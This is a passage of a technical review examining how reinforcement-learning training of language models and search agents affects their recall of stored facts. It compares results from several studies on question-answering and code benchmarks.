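| Bamboogle | 0.120 | 0.112 | 0.293 |
| Average | 0.181 | 0.207 | 0.271 |

Reinforcement learning improved scores on every dataset, including the five that supplied no training questions, so the model did more than memorise training answers. Supervised fine-tuning did better on NQ, a training set, but lowered scores on TriviaQA and PopQA.

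Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, measured how much of such a gain comes from formatting. They used a method close to GRPO to train GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, to answer TriviaQA questions from memory. Besides EM, they reported a looser score, for which another language model extracts one short answer from the output and a program checks whether that answer contains the reference answer.

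| Test set | EM before | EM after | Extracted answer before | Extracted answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 36.5% | 63.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| NQ | 6.0% | 18.2% | 30.7% | 34.9% |
| HotpotQA | 7.5% | 17.0% | 25.5% | 27.6% |

On TriviaQA, EM rose by 27.1 points and the looser score by 9.9, so nearly two thirds of the EM gain came from changes in how the model wrote its answers. The share was about the same on NQ and higher on HotpotQA.

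Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) provide a check on the Search-R1 baseline in *Beyond Reasoning*. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B and two other models of similar size to answer factual questions immediately, without a search tool or written reasoning. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged the answers by meaning. By this measure, training with an exact-match reward improved Qwen2.5-7B on NQ only from 21.4% to 25.1%. In Jin and colleagues' Search-R1 baseline, the same instruction-tuned model's exact-match score on NQ doubled, from 13.4% to 27.0%. The two studies used different prompts and test questions, and Jin and colleagues' model could reason before answering. Even so, the comparison suggests that the model already knew about a fifth of the answers before RL training, and that exact-match training mostly taught it to phrase them as the dataset does.

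### Recalling facts the model already has

When Yang and colleagues used the judge's verdict as the reward, Qwen2.5-7B reached 34.1% on NQ, a gain of nearly 13 points. Across the three models, accuracy on TriviaQA, NQ and PopQA rose by about 10 points on average. The researchers had removed every test question about a fact that appeared in the training questions, so the models could not have learned these answers during training.

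Some of this gain may come from answers becoming easier for the judge to recognise as correct. Yang and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with people's on 200 answers. The judge never accepted an answer that people rejected, but it rejected answers that people accepted in about 11% of cases before training and 5% after. If the 200 answers were typical, this accounts for about six points of the measured gain, which is roughly the whole gain on PopQA (5 to 8 points) but less than half of the gain on NQ (13 to 16 points).

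To find out where the remaining gain came from, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each test question from the untrained model and looked at the questions that its most likely answer got wrong. Training corrected about 84% of these questions when at least 65 of the samples were correct, about 52% when 9 to 16 were, and 6 to 13% when none were. The trained model was about as likely to answer correctly at least once in one or two attempts as the untrained model was in 16 or 32, but the gap nearly closed when each had 256 attempts. Training therefore mostly raised the probability of answers the model could already produce.

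The most useful training questions were those the untrained model had never answered correctly in 128 samples. They made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the gain from the full dataset. Training on an equal number of questions that the model usually got right produced 31%. Most groups of answers sampled for the harder questions must have been all wrong, but the model attempted them many times during training, and GRPO strongly reinforced the rare right answers. On SimpleQA, which is so hard that the untrained models scored 4 to 5%, training brought no meaningful gain.

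Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, propose that reinforcement learning teaches a model to navigate knowledge it already has. To identify medical procedure code 57.95, for example, a reasoning model first recalls the chapter of the code book, then the range 57.0 to 57.99, and then the procedure, which is replacing a urinary catheter. An instruction-tuned model tends to guess immediately. On a test of medical codes, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 23.7 points higher than the instruction-tuned DeepSeek-V3. When the prompt told both models to work through the hierarchy step by step, the gap shrank to 7.5 points, so DeepSeek-V3 knew many of the answers but did not recall them without that instruction. The two models differ in more than one stage of training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect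 of reinforcement learning.

In a controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on PopQA facts that the model got wrong and whose subject and answer never occurred together in a large collection of text. They tested it on facts that occurred often in that text but that the model had got wrong in three attempts. The test facts involved different relations from the training facts, so training on birthplaces, for example, could not directly improve answers about other birthplaces. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 0 to 10.1% with GRPO, but only to 0.96% with supervised fine-tuning.

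The starting score is zero because of how the questions were chosen. A model that answers a question correctly a tenth of the time fails three attempts in a row 73% of the time, so the untrained model would probably have got some right on a fourth try. The score of under 1% after supervised fine-tuning suggests that this effect was small.

Zhang and colleagues then varied the training method to see which part of GRPO mattered. GRPO reached 3.4% when the model trained only on attempts it had made at the start, and 10.1% when it made fresh attempts before every update. Repeatedly fine-tuning the model on its own latest correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, reached 9.6%, which is statistically indistinguishable from 10.1%. Yang and colleagues disagree about the penalties. They found that a similar method that used only correct answers took Qwen2.5-7B to 27.0% on NQ, compared with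 34.1% for GRPO. The two methods may have refreshed the model's answers at different rates, which would matter if fresh attempts drive the gain.

Other experiments give some support to the idea that a model can learn to recall facts it already stores. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that models can reach correct answers by reasoning that they miss in many direct attempts. Calderon and colleagues found that models built to reason recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not state directly, but only 5 to 15% of the facts they had not encoded. However, better reasoning cannot fully explain the improvement from training, because Yang and colleagues' models improved without writing out any reasoning. Ma and Hewitt's model did reason, but its reasoning grew only from 94 to 107 tokens on average and did not look more systematic. Where training had corrected an answer, the model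 often stated the right one sooner.

### Searching one's own memory

*SSRL* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models to answer from memory in the format of a search agent. The model writes a query between search tags, as a Search-R1 agent does, but instead of sending it to a search engine, it writes the "retrieved" passage itself and continues until it answers. Fan and colleagues trained with GRPO on NQ and HotpotQA, using a reward for a correct answer and a small one for correct format. They left the passages out of the loss, so most of the training signal went to the queries, reasoning and answers. This improved accuracy, even though the model had written the passages.

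Before training, the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B averaged 25.0% EM on six question sets when it reasoned step by step. Self-search training raised the average to 43.1%, and ordinary reinforcement learning without search raised it to 38.6%, so the self-search format accounts for 4.5 points of the gain. Llama-3.2-3B scored 20.7% before training, 35.2% with self-search and 26.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Both self-search models beat versions of Search-R1 built on the same models and tested with Google. But when Fan and colleagues started from the 8B base model, Search-R1 scored higher, 40.4% to 34.4%.

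Because the format is the same, they could replace the model's invented passages with real search results and test the model without further training. The table gives average EM for the instruction-tuned models.

| Model | Own passages only | Up to three real searches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.2% | 41.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.1% | 35.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 26.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.2% | 47.9% |

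Three of the four models could use real passages despite training only on passages they wrote themselves. Qwen2.5-7B gained nearly 18 points, so even after training to make the most of its memory, it lacked or could not recall many answers that a search found. Llama-3.1-8B did worse with real results, falling from 48.0% to 33.2% on NQ. Fan and colleagues suggest that real passages differ too much from those it learned to write. It lost only 1.5 points with one real search and 2.9 when every search was real, so the drop with three real searches may be partly noise.

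### Why outcome training rarely adds facts

A search agent reads thousands of Wikipedia passages during training, but the mask on retrieved text means it learns only from what it writes after reading them. It uses the same weights to answer closed-book questions, where it has no passage, so some of this learning could carry over.

*SE-BENCH* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested for such carry-over with facts that no model could have learned before. The researchers gave meaningless names to 268 functions from NumPy, a popular Python library, and rewrote the documentation to match. The function for an average, for example, became "kocito". The model trained on 718 simple programming tasks, each with the relevant documentation, and then had to solve new tasks with the renamed library and no documentation. Qwen3-8B scored 0% on these new tasks before training. When it could read the documentation,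 it solved 85.3% of the single-function tasks in at least one of 64 attempts.

The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO in two versions. In the open-book version, the documentation stayed in the context during the weight update, as retrieved passages do in a search agent. In the closed-book version, the model wrote its solutions with the documentation in view, but they removed it before the weight update. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy on tasks that need one renamed function and on tasks that need several.

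| Training | One function | Several functions |
|---|---|---|
| Open-book, supervised or GRPO | 0% | 0% |
| Closed-book, GRPO | 0% | 0% |
| Closed-book, supervised | 39.6% | 11.6% |
| Closed-book, supervised and then GRPO | 54.4% | 17.9% |

Open-book training stored no facts in the model's weights, even when it was supervised. A model that can copy a name from its context can answer without storing the name. This is the closest published parallel to training a search agent on unfamiliar facts, but it is an extreme case because a search agent often already has some chance of recalling the answer.

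To find out why closed-book GRPO fails, Yuan and colleagues started with a version of reinforcement learning that closely imitates supervised training and restored GRPO's features one at a time. The starting version scored 51.0%. Restoring the usual smaller learning rate lowered the score to 31.7%, and restoring either clipping or normalised advantages lowered it to zero.

They explain that clipping blocks the large change in probability that a new name requires. If each update can raise a token's probability by at most 20%, a token that starts at one in a million would need about 72 updates to reach 50%, but each function appears in fewer than three training tasks on average. They suggest that negative advantages erase new associations before they become firm, but leave the exact mechanism open.

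Once supervised training had taught the model the names, GRPO raised the score by nearly 15 points. In samples of failed solutions, invented features of the library's arrays fell from 37% to 10% of all errors. Errors in function names and their parameters did not fall much. The model had learned to avoid code it had low confidence in, but it still recalled some details incorrectly.

In *From Memorization to Absorption*, Hou, An and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness with ordinary facts. They gave Qwen3-4B supervised training on wiki pages about subjects it did not know, then continued training with one of several methods. On closed-book questions about the pages, the untrained model averaged 4.3%. The model averaged 14.1% after further supervised training, but only 1.8% after GRPO. It almost never answered an unfamiliar question correctly, so nearly every GRPO group contained only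 wrong answers.

Their remedy adds a correct answer, which the model writes while it can see the page, to each group of eight attempts. If all eight attempts are wrong and rewards are 1 or 0, the added answer has an advantage of 1 − 1/9 = 0.89 and each wrong attempt has −0.11. Once five of the eight attempts are right, the added answer's advantage drops to 0.33, so the model relies less on the added answer as it learns. They don't divide advantages by the standard deviation, and they also remove clipping for the added answer. The model then averaged 35.1%, compared with 49.3% for the untrained model when it could see the page.

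In a second test, the pages contradicted what the model believed. Hou and colleagues sampled five answers to each question. The old belief appeared in at least one of the five for 89.9% of questions before training, 39.6% after further supervised training and 24.9% after GRPO, about the same as with their own method (24.1%). But GRPO's average accuracy on the new facts was only 14.2%, compared with 43.7% for their method. Penalizing wrong answers can evidently remove an old belief without teaching the model the correct one.

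GRPO after supervised training helped in Yuan and colleagues' experiment and hurt in Hou and colleagues'. A likely reason is that the models began GRPO with different success rates. Yuan and colleagues' model already solved two fifths of the single-function tasks, so many groups would have contained both successes and failures, while Hou and colleagues' model rarely succeeded.

### Search agents without the search tool

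The most direct way to learn how search training affects a model's knowledge is to give the model a closed-book test before and after training. Few researchers have done this, and Jin and colleagues did not report such a test for Search-R1. Search-R1's ordinary scores don't show what it can recall either, because the published 7B version searched on every question when *AdaSearch* (2025) re-evaluated it.

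Comparing finished agents doesn't show how training changed what a model knows. *REDSearcher* (2026) reports that its agent scored lowest of the systems compared when none had tools, and takes this as a sign that the agent relies less on memorised facts, but the agent may have started from a model that knew less.

Measurements made during training give more direct evidence of how the model's own knowledge changes. In the preliminary run for SAAS, the share of training questions that the model could answer unaided nearly doubled between steps 100 and 300, though it may have memorised some of the answers.

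*MMSearch-R1* reports that, on two sets of questions about images, training increased the share that its agent, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, answered correctly without searching. The paper concludes that the agent had become better at using its internal knowledge. But the agent could choose whether to search, so the share would rise without any improvement in recall if it searched less often on questions it could already answer.

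The reward encouraged that choice. It adds a score for a correct answer, weighted 0.9, to a score for correct format, weighted 0.1. If the agent searched, a penalty factor of 0.1 applies to the answer score. Read literally, the formula multiplies the answer score by 0.1, so a correct, well-formatted answer earns 1 without a search and 0.19 with one. If the factor instead means a 10% reduction, the answer with a search earns 0.91. The second reading seems more likely, because the trained agent still made 67% of the searches it was allowed. Without the penalty, the agent ended up searching on almost every question.

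Two studies tested the model without the tool before and after reinforcement learning. In the medical experiment by Chen, Zhang and Cai, an outcome reward raised accuracy without passages by about 10 points. In *Incentivizing Self-Learning in Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Kong, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained Intern-S2-Preview, a 35-billion-parameter model, to prove mathematical theorems with access to a textbook. The model could open the table of contents, search the book by keyword and read whole sections. The books contained no solutions to the exercises, and the loss excluded everything the model read. A proof counted as correct only if it passed all eight reviews by another language model. The reward included a bonus for correct proofs that used the book, and the training gave less credit to unproductive reading.

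Kong and colleagues ran the tests on 626 problems that were not in the training set, with the book, without it, and with three altered versions of it.

| What the model could read | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The problem's own textbook | 51.5% | 79.5% |
| Nothing | 55.7% | 71.7% |
| Another textbook on the same subject | 49.6% | 75.2% |
| Its own textbook without the source section and the eight around it | 49.0% | 74.6% |
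| Its own textbook without nine other sections | 53.0% | 79.8% |

After training, the model's accuracy rose by 16 points without retrieved text and by 28 points with it. Retrieved text had lowered accuracy by 4.2 points before training, perhaps because the model used it badly, but raised it by 7.8 points afterwards. So 16 of the 28 points reflect better unaided answers, and the other 12 reflect better use of retrieved text.

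The model probably gained little by memorising the textbooks. The same model trained on the same problems without a book improved from 55.7% to 68.5%, so at most about three points of the 16-point gain could come from what the agent read, and a difference that small could be due to chance. With the book, accuracy rose by 29.9 points on probability and statistics, a subject that Kong and colleagues kept out of training, and by 31.5 points on new problems from the training books. Removing the section that a problem came from lowered the trained model's accuracy by about five points, while removing nine other sections did not lower it, so the model was using what it read.

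Neither experiment tests the recall of isolated facts. Proofs depend mainly on reasoning, and a model can often use reasoning to rule out some options in a medical exam. Researchers train most search agents on single-fact and multi-hop questions, and no comparable test has settled whether closed-book recall improves or declines on these. The recall experiments suggest that it should improve only if the agent practises recall, because fresh attempts at remembering produced the gains. An agent that searches on every question gets little of this practice.

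Kong and colleagues also trained a version with a reward for correct proofs alone, the closest to an ordinary outcome reward. Its accuracy with the book available rose from 51.5% to 74.9%, but the share of attempts in which it opened the book fell from 36.9% to 6.7%. They suggest that a model that can solve more problems unaided has less reason to consult the book. The version with the bonus and the reading credit opened the book in 58.4% of attempts and reached 79.5% accuracy, so the model trained on outcomes alone had mostly stopped using a source that could still have helped it.
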